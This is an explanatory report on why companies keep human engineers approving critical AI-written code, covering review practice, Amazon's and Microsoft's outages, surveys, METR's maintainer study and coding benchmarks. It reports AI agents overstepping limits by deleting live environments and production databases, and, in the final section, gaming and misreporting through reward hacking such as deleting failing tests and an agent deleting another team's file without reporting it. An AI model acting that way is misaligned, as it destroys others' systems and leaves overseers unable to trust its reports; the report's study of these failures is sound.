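# Why companies keep human engineers approving critical AI-written code changes

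## How a code change reaches users and what a human approval does

In code review, someone reads a proposed change to a program before the change takes effect. Programmers have done this for decades, and for nearly all of that time one person wrote the change and another read it. AI agents now write most new code at the leading AI laboratories. These agents are AI models that can edit files, run commands and work towards a goal for hours without help. People still approve a lot of this code, and they are least willing to give up approving critical changes, where a failure could do severe or hard-to-reverse harm, for example to security, payments, safety or stored data.

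Companies keep human reviewers for at least two reasons. A reviewer may catch a mistake, and an approval puts the reviewer's name on record even if they never read the code.

### From request to release

Suppose a British online shop has an address form that rejects any postcode with a stray space after it. An engineer at the shop describes the problem to an agent and asks for a fix. That engineer is the invoker, the person who set the agent to work. The agent makes its own copy of the codebase (the shared code that the shop runs on), finds the form, and adds a line that removes spaces before the form checks the postcode. This might take two minutes.

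Customers see no difference yet. The agent next opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that goes through checks before it joins the shared codebase. The pull request consists mostly of a diff, which lists the lines to be removed and their replacements, and also includes a short description. Because the agent wrote the code, this is an agent-authored pull request, regardless of whose name appears at the top.

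Opening the pull request starts the automated tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test might enter "SW1A 1AA" with a space at the end and pass because the form now accepts it.

Many companies now add automated review, in which software, usually an AI model, reads the diff and comments on it. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude reads every proposed change to the codebase before it can merge, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how AI is speeding up its work. The company also ran the tool over its past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. That is a good result because engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the tool would still have missed about two thirds of them.

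Next, a person reviews the change. Suppose she is a colleague who used to work on deliveries. She notices that the agent's line removes every space, including the one in the middle of the postcode, and she knows that the courier's label printer won't accept "SW1A1AA". No test covered the printer. She leaves a comment, the agent corrects the line, and she approves the change. Her review counts as independent because she neither wrote the change nor asked the agent to write it. The service that hosts the code records her approval with her name and the time, and the shop can set it to block any change without an approval.

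Someone can now merge the pull request, accepting it into the shared codebase. The shop still has to release the change by building a new version of the program and putting it into production, the machines that real customers use. Careful companies release to a small share of customers first and watch the error counts. If something goes wrong, an engineer can revert the change by merging another one that undoes it.

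Reverting a change restores the old code but doesn't undo what the faulty code has already done. If the faulty version had gone out, some parcels would have left with bad labels, and a revert wouldn't have corrected them. For a postcode error, this is an irritation. If the change had deleted customers' old addresses, they would still be missing after the revert.

### What the reviewer is there for

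The colleague in this example did several jobs. She found a defect. The invoker learned about the label printer from her, and she learned how the form treats postcodes. She could also have said whether anyone wanted the change, regardless of whether it worked. If the shop meant to replace the form next month, the best review would have been to recommend dropping the change. She also left a record of who is responsible for the change.

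Researchers had a similar list well before agents arrived. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) summarise older literature in which review serves several purposes besides finding defects: passing on knowledge, bringing in new team members, keeping the team aware of what is going on, and governance. They then develop a theory of how AI affects those purposes. They gathered 38,709 engineering articles and Reddit threads, took a random sample of 3,100 that dealt with code review, and used a language model to label the claims in them. From those labels they built, largely by hand, a map of what practitioners think causes what. The map is good evidence of what programmers believe and argue, but it can't show that the beliefs are true, and they present it as a theory for others to test.

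The record is the only one of these purposes that an approval serves even when the reviewer does no work. If the colleague had been busy, seen that the tests passed, and pressed the button after four seconds, the hosting service would have stored the same approval. The change would have had a named approver, but the defect would have gone through and nobody would have learned anything about label printers. Programmers call this rubber-stamping, and it appears throughout the material that Agarwal and colleagues collected.

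It is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer understood the change they approved. One rough method is to separate silent approvals, which have no written comment, from substantive reviews, which have at least one. But a reviewer who reads every line carefully and finds nothing to say is counted as silent, while one who complains about a variable name and misses a bug is counted as substantive. Comments are a sign that someone engaged with the change, but understanding it also means being able to explain what the code does, why it does it that way, and what would break if someone altered it.

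AI may widen this gap. Practitioners in the sample say AI-written code is polished and idiomatic, which makes it look competently written and lowers a reviewer's guard. They also complain that there is no colleague to ask about an odd line, so the reviewer often has to work out its purpose from the code itself. Agarwal and colleagues use the term comprehension debt for the understanding that a team fails to build when it merges code after shallow reviews. The team later has to debug or extend code that none of its members ever understood. One practitioner said that nobody owns code whose logic no human has deeply reviewed.

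The Anthropic team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This may be less new than it sounds, because no single engineer ever understood all of a large program. But teams could usually count on whoever wrote each part to understand it, and a pull request written by an agent doesn't come with such a person.

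The invoker is the nearest substitute, but it isn't obvious whether to count them as a kind of author or as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that in public projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, the invoker was the only person who examined 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests, against a comparable 21.5% for human-written ones. Those changes got independent review only if the invoker counts as a reviewer. The researchers found that the rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the human rate depending on this choice. The right choice probably depends on the purpose of the review. The invoker can judge very well whether the change is wanted and sees the machine-written code with fairly fresh eyes, but their approval is a very weak check on their own judgement.

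In the same data, more than half of the agent-authored pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. People were therefore reviewing more of the agents' work, at least in public projects, but these figures don't measure how closely they looked.

### What the record is worth

The value of having an approver's name on record depends partly on the type of legal claim someone brings after a failure. In a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that a person or company caused harm by failing to take reasonable care, so evidence of whether a competent engineer examined the change can directly affect the result.

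Strict liability is legal responsibility for harm from a defective product, whether or not anyone was careless. Proving that it was careful does not generally excuse the producer, so a careful review helps mainly by keeping the defect out of the product.

Contractual liability is responsibility for breaking a promise in a contract, such as a promise to keep a service running. The contract usually defines what counts as a breach and often limits how much the supplier has to pay.

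### Critical changes, and approvals for things other than code

The postcode fix was not a critical change, though it could easily have been one. Whether a change is critical depends on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. Size is a poor guide, since one line can open the payroll records to every employee and a thousand lines of new help text can do very little damage. One practitioner rule in the collection of Agarwal and colleagues requires a human to write and a lead engineer to review any code that touches security, authentication (the part of a program that checks who is logging in) or core data structures. That is stricter than most people would now want, because it bars AI from writing such code, but its list of sensitive areas is typical.

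Harm can also occur when a company releases a new version to production, and some companies ask for a separate approval at that point. Other risky actions need no pull request at all. An engineer or an agent with the right permissions can type a command that grants someone access to a system, changes a setting on a live server or deletes a database. A reviewer then has no diff to read and no code change to revert. A company that requires approval for merges but gives its agents broad permissions elsewhere is therefore protected against only some of the harm they can do.

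Companies are still working out where agents may act alone. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026) reports that Katelyn Lesse, who heads platform engineering at Anthropic, said in October that Claude writes all of her team's code while engineers handle design and verification. Anthropic already lets agents repair tests with no human involved. It is considering how to let them change the codebase directly, but engineering managers remain very cautious about this. Starting with tests makes sense because a broken test does not reach customers. However, reviewers rely partly on tests when approving other changes, and a repair that makes a failing test pass can also make it check less.

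### When writing became faster than reading

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code first came out in February 2025. The 80% figure is conservative because the company's attribution method misses some of Claude's work, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

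OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), which drew on a Business Insider account. The figure is best taken as an impression, since Brockman also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing.

In April 2026, Google said that 75% of its new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Earlier that year, the finance chief of its parent company, Alphabet, had told investors that agents wrote about half the code and engineers then reviewed it, according to Computer Weekly. "Reviewed" and "approved" describe different things, though the change in wording may not mean much. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that by October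 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the percentage relevant and the company was tracking productivity and quality instead.

These companies count slightly different things, so ranking them would not be very useful, but the effect on review is similar. Code review developed when writing a change took much longer than reading one. If a change took eight hours to write and one hour to review, review was a ninth of the work, and one engineer could check the output of several others without much strain. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, it takes 48 minutes, and the one-hour review becomes more than half of the total time. Even if the writing took no time at all, the whole process could run at most nine times faster than before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole.

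Anthropic cites that law in describing its own situation and says human code review has become a new bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But they are a reasonable measure of how much reviewers have to read.

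Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found the same pressure across the company. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and human attention had become the limit on what the agents could produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports two more of their findings. The number of commits (saved sets of code changes) that engineers made had risen fivefold in six months, and in sessions with Claude, the agent spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a human to respond.

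Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, discusses an estimate that someone in engineering or research, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in one week, which has only 168 hours. The estimate includes plans, progress notes and discarded attempts, so nobody would need to read all of it to review the code responsibly. But even if only a tenth deserved a careful look, reading it would take 42 hours, a full working week. It would probably take longer, because 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and code that might hide a bug is slower to read.

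The most common response to rising review load that practitioners described to Agarwal and colleagues is to read each change less closely. Others spend more of their day on review, which many of them find more tiring than writing code. A third option is to let software clear routine changes and reserve human review for changes that could do serious damage. The Claude Code team takes this approach, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) calls risk-based human approval.

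## Amazon's outages and its rule on senior approval

The Financial Times linked Amazon outages in December 2025 and March 2026 to AI tools. Amazon denied that AI was to blame, but confirmed that it had added a peer review requirement after the December outage. In March, the newspaper reported that less experienced engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon also denied. These incidents help show what human approval can prevent, partly because a reviewer may have had no code to read in the December outage.

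### The Kiro disruption

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers were using. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to a Financial Times story that Reuters summarised in February 2026. An environment is roughly the servers and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding one this way can be a sensible fix for a stubborn fault on a test system that nobody relies on.

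The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending. Amazon said that the disruption affected only that service, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The region was one of two in China, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon called the outage brief but did not say how long it lasted, and it did not deny that the engineers were using Kiro.

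The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about whether there was a second outage. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that errors by AI agents had led to two outages within a few months, and that both were "small but entirely foreseeable", The Stack reports. Amazon says the claim of a second event at AWS is entirely false. Since the employee is unnamed and Amazon flatly denies the claim, it is safest to count only the first.

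They also disagree about the cause. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro inherited them. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which draws on the Financial Times, adds that significant changes normally needed approval from several people and that the extra permissions let Kiro proceed without it. The article is a weak source for such an important detail, but its account fits what Amazon said about the role. If this account is right, Amazon already had an approval rule that covered the change.

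Amazon argues that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem with that role's permissions. This is true, but the agent still chose deletion from the actions those permissions allowed. An engineer who knew customers were using the system would probably have looked for a less disruptive fix.

### Approving an action rather than code

Another engineer reading a diff would probably not have prevented the Kiro outage, because the harm came from an action on a live system. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on a pull request, but a command to delete an environment takes effect at once. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted a company's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. In April 2026 another agent deleted a startup's production database and its volume backups in nine seconds, too fast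 for anyone watching to understand the command and stop it.

The most reliable remedy is to narrow the agent's access. An agent without permission to delete production systems can't delete them, even if it reasons badly and its supervisor is tired. If an agent sometimes needs to run a dangerous command, the company can hold the command until a second person confirms it. This is much easier than code review, since the approver mainly has to know what the command will destroy and whether anyone is using it. If the engineers had needed to ask a colleague whether Kiro should delete the live Cost Explorer environment, the colleague would quite likely have said no. Such requests have to be rare, because someone who gets fifty a day will soon approve them without reading them.

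Amazon said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether it meant access for agents. If a peer approves an engineer's access and an agent using it later decides to delete something, the peer will not have reviewed the deletion. Such a review would have helped in December only if the peer had noticed that the role was too broad.

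### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). For about six hours on Thursday 5 March, customers could not check out, view their account details or see prices. Amazon blamed that outage on an erroneous code deployment, Tom's Hardware reports.

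Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the incidents at their weekly operations meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, reports that the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the failures spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that the later one no longer mentioned AI. The change might have been meant to hide the cause or to correct a mistaken draft.

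Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept without qualification. The wiki was already wrong and the engineer could have checked the advice, but it came from the AI tool. Someone who had opened the wiki page might have noticed how old it was.

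The rest of the dispute is smaller than it looks, and both accounts could be mostly accurate. An engineer who asks an AI tool how to change a setting and then types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The internal document also covered a pattern since the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's reply covered a single week. It remains unclear how many of the earlier incidents involved AI.

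Among Amazon's outages, the wiki incident is the best argument for senior approval. An engineer who had worked on the system for years might have known the advice was wrong, much as the reviewer of the postcode fix knew about the label printer. But a reviewer who checked by asking the same AI tool would have got the same answer, so review only helps if the reviewer knows something the tool doesn't provide. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have, and limits on how far an error can spread are useful even when nobody spots it.

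For the six-hour outage, a staged release looks like a better remedy than senior approval. An "erroneous code deployment" could mean that the code was faulty or that sound code was deployed badly, and another reviewer could have helped only if the code was faulty. A staged release could have caught either problem, because orders drop within minutes when customers can't check out. If Amazon had released the change to one customer in a hundred and stopped automatically when their orders fell, most shoppers would never have noticed. Amazon did not say which outage involved the wiki, so it may have been this one. Too little is public about the other incidents to judge them.

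### What the approval rule covered

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who oversees Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, reportedly told staff in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change (Financial Times, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). The rule applied to the retail business, not AWS. As reported, it did not cover senior engineers' own use of AI, although they can also get bad advice from a tool.

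Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also describes a temporary programme.

Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Its statement to Canadian Occupational Safety was narrower, denying that junior and mid-level engineers now needed senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. Both statements may be consistent with what Treadwell wrote. According to Fortune (2026), the meeting was partly meant to introduce the new guardrails, so managers may have dropped or softened the rule there. Or Amazon may have tightened approval for critical systems whether or not AI was involved, which would make its denial literally true.

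It isn't clear whether any of this still applies. A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June, and Amazon says the rule for AI-assisted changes never existed.

Once engineers use AI for most of their work, a rule like the reported one would require senior staff to approve nearly everything their junior colleagues do. Last Week in AWS similarly complained that the peer review introduced after the Kiro outage relies on the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs in October and January, although Roytburg notes that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, who may not have reviewed much code. The complaint applies more to a rule covering all AI-assisted changes than to one covering only rare, dangerous actions. Limiting extra checks to the most critical systems would make better use of senior engineers' time.

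### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within days of one another in November 2026. Woodruff, who worries a great deal about unreviewed AI code, concedes that nobody can trace any of the outages to it. The best documented is Microsoft's. Most users of Exchange Online, its email service, could not reach their mailboxes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that parts of Britain's National Health Service lost email and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service.

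In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a latent Windows defect on the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online. The defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was not present in ordinary copies of Windows. That day, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, the gateways had taken on traffic from Teams, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have coped with this combination.

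Microsoft had introduced the defect in July in a fix for those servers, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Drawing on the preliminary report, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the failure to lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. A machine with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more can end up waiting for the same lock. Under heavy load, this exhausted the servers' processors and memory. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem was milder.

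When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. The barriers meant to keep the failure within one region didn't work, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), and waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't reverse this one because it was months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour, then bring the servers back in batches.

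A specialist reviewing the change might have questioned the lock, but would have struggled to tell from a diff how it would behave at peak load on a machine with many cores. Load tests on the newer hardware would have had a better chance of revealing the problem. A staged release could have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, but it would not have helped much with the July fix, which showed no problems anywhere for months. Working barriers between regions would have kept the outage smaller, and Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, counts their failure among its main causes.

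Microsoft said on 13 November, a week before its final report, that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". The company did not say who or what had written the July fix. Nothing suggests that an agent was involved, but Woodruff goes slightly beyond the evidence in treating the fix as human-written code that people had reviewed properly.

The other November outages are less well explained. On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every departure in the country for over four hours after a flood of connection attempts made old telecommunications equipment unstable. The agency was still investigating the root cause several days later. Woodruff also lists outages at the software company Workday, the bank Chase and United Airlines, and counts seven affected organisations in five days.

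Woodruff argues that careful engineering already lets serious bugs through, and that the growing load on reviewers will make this worse. The worry is reasonable, but more human review would not obviously catch a bug like Microsoft's, which a human reader would have struggled to find.

### Surveys that blame AI code

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey in which 81% of engineering leaders said that their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The respondents were 300 senior leaders at large US and British companies with complex, mission-critical software, surveyed in July and August 2026. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells AI-powered tools for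 finding the causes of software failures, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

A bigger problem than the sponsor is that the 81% figure is the share of organisations reporting at least one such incident, not the share of incidents that AI caused. Suppose AI writes half of a company's code, and this code is exactly as reliable as the rest. If the company has three incidents in six months, each from a single piece of faulty code, the chance that at least one involves AI code is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. A survey could therefore produce a figure like 81% even if AI code were no worse than human code.

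The respondents may also be wrong about the causes. "Linked to" could cover anything from a bug an agent wrote to bad advice from a wiki, and a senior manager answering a questionnaire may never have seen the investigation. In the same survey, 93% said an AI hallucination (a confident but false output) had led to a wrong diagnosis of an incident's root cause. If wrong diagnoses are that common, some of the incidents behind the 81% may have been misdiagnosed too. Although Amazon's managers had access to the company's own records, drafts of a single document differed on whether to mention AI.

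The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. This figure is also an impression, but it concerns understanding more directly than the outage question does. It suggests that many of these companies knowingly release code that nobody there could fully explain.

Better evidence would compare how often AI-written and human-written changes cause incidents, or how often engineers revert them. Woodruff cites a partial attempt at this by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Among about 22,000 developers, production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in teams that used AI heavily. Counting incidents is better than asking managers to remember them, but those teams may also have changed in other ways. Pull requests written with AI are often several times larger, so each one is more likely to contain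 a mistake even if the individual lines are no worse.

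## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would not merge

Incident counts depend on the quality of the code and on everything else that changed at a company when its engineers started using AI. Asking a software project's maintainers whether they would accept individual changes is a more direct test of quality. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this with AI-written code that had already passed its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

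### What the maintainers judged

The code came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source projects. For each task, an agent gets a description of the problem and a copy of the code as it was before the fix. The agent writes a change, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether it works. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited their scores on the benchmark as a sign of progress.

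METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on pytest, which programmers use to run tests. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the tasks. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A maintainer either accepted each pull request or asked for changes and gave the main reason for refusing it.

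The maintainers knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but METR did not tell them which. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and their own projects had already merged the human-written changes.

METR included 47 of those human changes as a baseline, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. It therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing AI code already includes this adjustment. Without the adjustment, they accepted only between a third and a half of that code.

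The 68% suggests that human approval is imprecise. Maintainers declined almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. They seem to have disagreed mostly about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of these changes as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable. The baseline includes only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and METR did not include that uncertainty in its results.

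### Why they said no

Maintainers refused some changes for poor code quality, because they were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. They refused others that solved the problem but broke something else. The most serious refusals were for changes that had bugs or did not solve the problem, despite passing the tests.

The maintainers' mix of reasons for rejecting code varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not do what was required. Claude Opus 4 had more failures that were only about quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in that area. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on quality.

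How much this matters for critical changes depends on why maintainers would reject the code. Verbose code won't immediately stop a payment system, but it may make later repairs slower and riskier. A security patch that leaves the vulnerability in place is dangerous as soon as someone merges it.

METR does not present the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. In the postcode example, one comment was enough for the agent to correct its mistake. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, which may have made them more cautious. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

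The study also used old models. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. METR found weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly in the maintainers' judgement than on the tests, and this result depended on which models it counted. The study is therefore good evidence that maintainers can reject much of the code that passes its tests, but poor evidence of how much they would reject today.

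Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular solution, so an equally good alternative may fail. In a small sample of code that had failed the SWE-bench tests, METR found this problem for only one task in 27.

### Newer models and a harder standard

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, presented a benchmark designed to assess whether a maintainer would merge a change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, from October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, based on projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task.

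Every task has a list of weighted criteria, some of which are blocking. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. For example, a change that fails only a style criterion worth 10% of the marks scores 90%, but it would score zero if it instead failed a blocking security criterion of the same weight.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version, explains that grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria. These cover whether the change behaves correctly, leaves other features working, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

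Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score so far, 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The other scores below are Cognition's own, from October.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
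| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The share of Fable 5.2's changes with no blocking fault is probably higher than 49.1%, because a change can lose marks for smaller faults that wouldn't stop a maintainer from merging it. These scores aren't comparable with METR's figures, because the tasks are different and the maintainers wrote their criteria in advance instead of reading each change. Fixed criteria are more consistent than METR's four reviewers were, but they can't cover a problem that nobody foresaw.

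Scores fell in version 2.0 because Cognition made the tasks larger and raised the standard. The model solutions touch 67% more files and change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the new version has 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 lost about nine points, while Gemini 4 Argon lost 21.

The requests are also less complete than those in many coding tests. Cognition contrasts them with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of a graph library and specifies the required speed-up, the features to leave out and how to treat the case where 1 equals True. Models have become very good at following instructions this detailed, but few engineers write them for a colleague. They expect a colleague to know the project's conventions and to notice what the request left out.

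Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap outside programming. It gave six current models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Cognition's checks also found problems in human work. For 80% of the tasks, its model solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because closer auditing kept finding subtle cases that the original did not handle. In one project, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in merged code that had passed the project's own review. Cognition reported the vulnerability to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

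### A security fix that passes every test

One of Cognition's criteria is that an agent should fix every instance of a bug. A request may mention a fault in one part of the code when a closely related part has the same fault.

Suppose the online shop from the postcode example lets customers download invoices. A customer complains that she can open strangers' invoices by changing the number in the web address. An engineer passes the complaint to an agent, which adds a check to the code behind the invoice page. The page no longer opens if the customer number on the invoice differs from that of the logged-in user. The agent also writes a test in which one customer requests another's invoice and is refused. The new test and all the old ones pass.

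But the shop's phone app fetches invoices through separate code with the same flaw, so anyone with the app can still read a stranger's invoice. The customer had only used the website, so her complaint didn't mention the app. If the shop merges the change and closes the complaint, it will stop looking for the problem.

The agent also wrote a new rule instead of using the codebase's existing function for deciding who may see a customer's documents. That function lets in support staff as well as the customer. The new rule leaves out support staff, so they can no longer open an invoice when someone calls about a bill. An engineer could add them to the new rule, but the shop would then have two rules to keep consistent. The next time it changes who may see documents, someone will probably update one and forget the other.

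A reviewer who had worked on the app would quite likely ask about it, and an automated reviewer might too, because it can search the app's code. Once someone has thought of the app, writing a test for it takes a few minutes. The existing tests missed the problem because nobody had thought of it, and the agent's new test relied on the same assumption as its fix.

### Rejected pull requests in ordinary projects

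Maintainers of public projects reject agents' work for many reasons besides bad code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined about 33,000 pull requests written by five coding agents. The unmerged ones tended to be larger and to change more files, and they often failed the projects' automated checks. Agents succeeded most often with documentation and similar chores, and least often with bug fixes and performance improvements.

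The researchers also read 600 of the pull requests to see what had gone wrong. Some duplicated another pull request, some added unwanted features, and in others the agent had misunderstood the request. Reviewers never gave some of them any real attention. A project's rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how many defects its reviewers catch. But an unwanted feature can pass every test, and a reviewer who rejects it saves the project years of maintenance.

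*More Code, Less Reuse*, a study from January 2026, found that duplication like that in the invoice example is common. Agents often ignored opportunities to reuse existing code, and their pull requests contained more redundancy than those of human developers. Still, the emotions in reviewers' comments were more often neutral or positive for AI-written pull requests than for human ones.

The researchers suspect that reviewers miss the code's redundancy because it looks plausible. Reviewers may instead be less inclined to get annoyed with software than with a colleague, in which case the tone of their comments is weak evidence of what they noticed. Still, this result counts somewhat against relying on human review. METR's maintainers objected to poor-quality code when asked to judge it, but reviewers in ordinary projects may be letting a lot of it through without complaint.

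CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reported in December 2025 that AI-written pull requests had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones, based on 470 open-source pull requests. The company used its own tool to find the issues, so the ratio partly reflects what the tool tends to flag. Like the Faros AI figure, it also counts problems per pull request, which makes longer changes look worse. AI-written code may well have more defects than human code, but this ratio isn't a reliable estimate of how many more.

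### Agents that cheat on the task

In the invoice example, the agent was trying to fix the bug. Sometimes agents instead find a shortcut that satisfies the check without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. An agent that can't fix a failing program might delete the failing test, or add a line that returns the expected answer only for the test's input.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*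 (2026).

These rates cover more than faked tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is closer to Kiro's deletion of a live environment than to tampering with a test, and a reviewer reading a diff would not have seen it.

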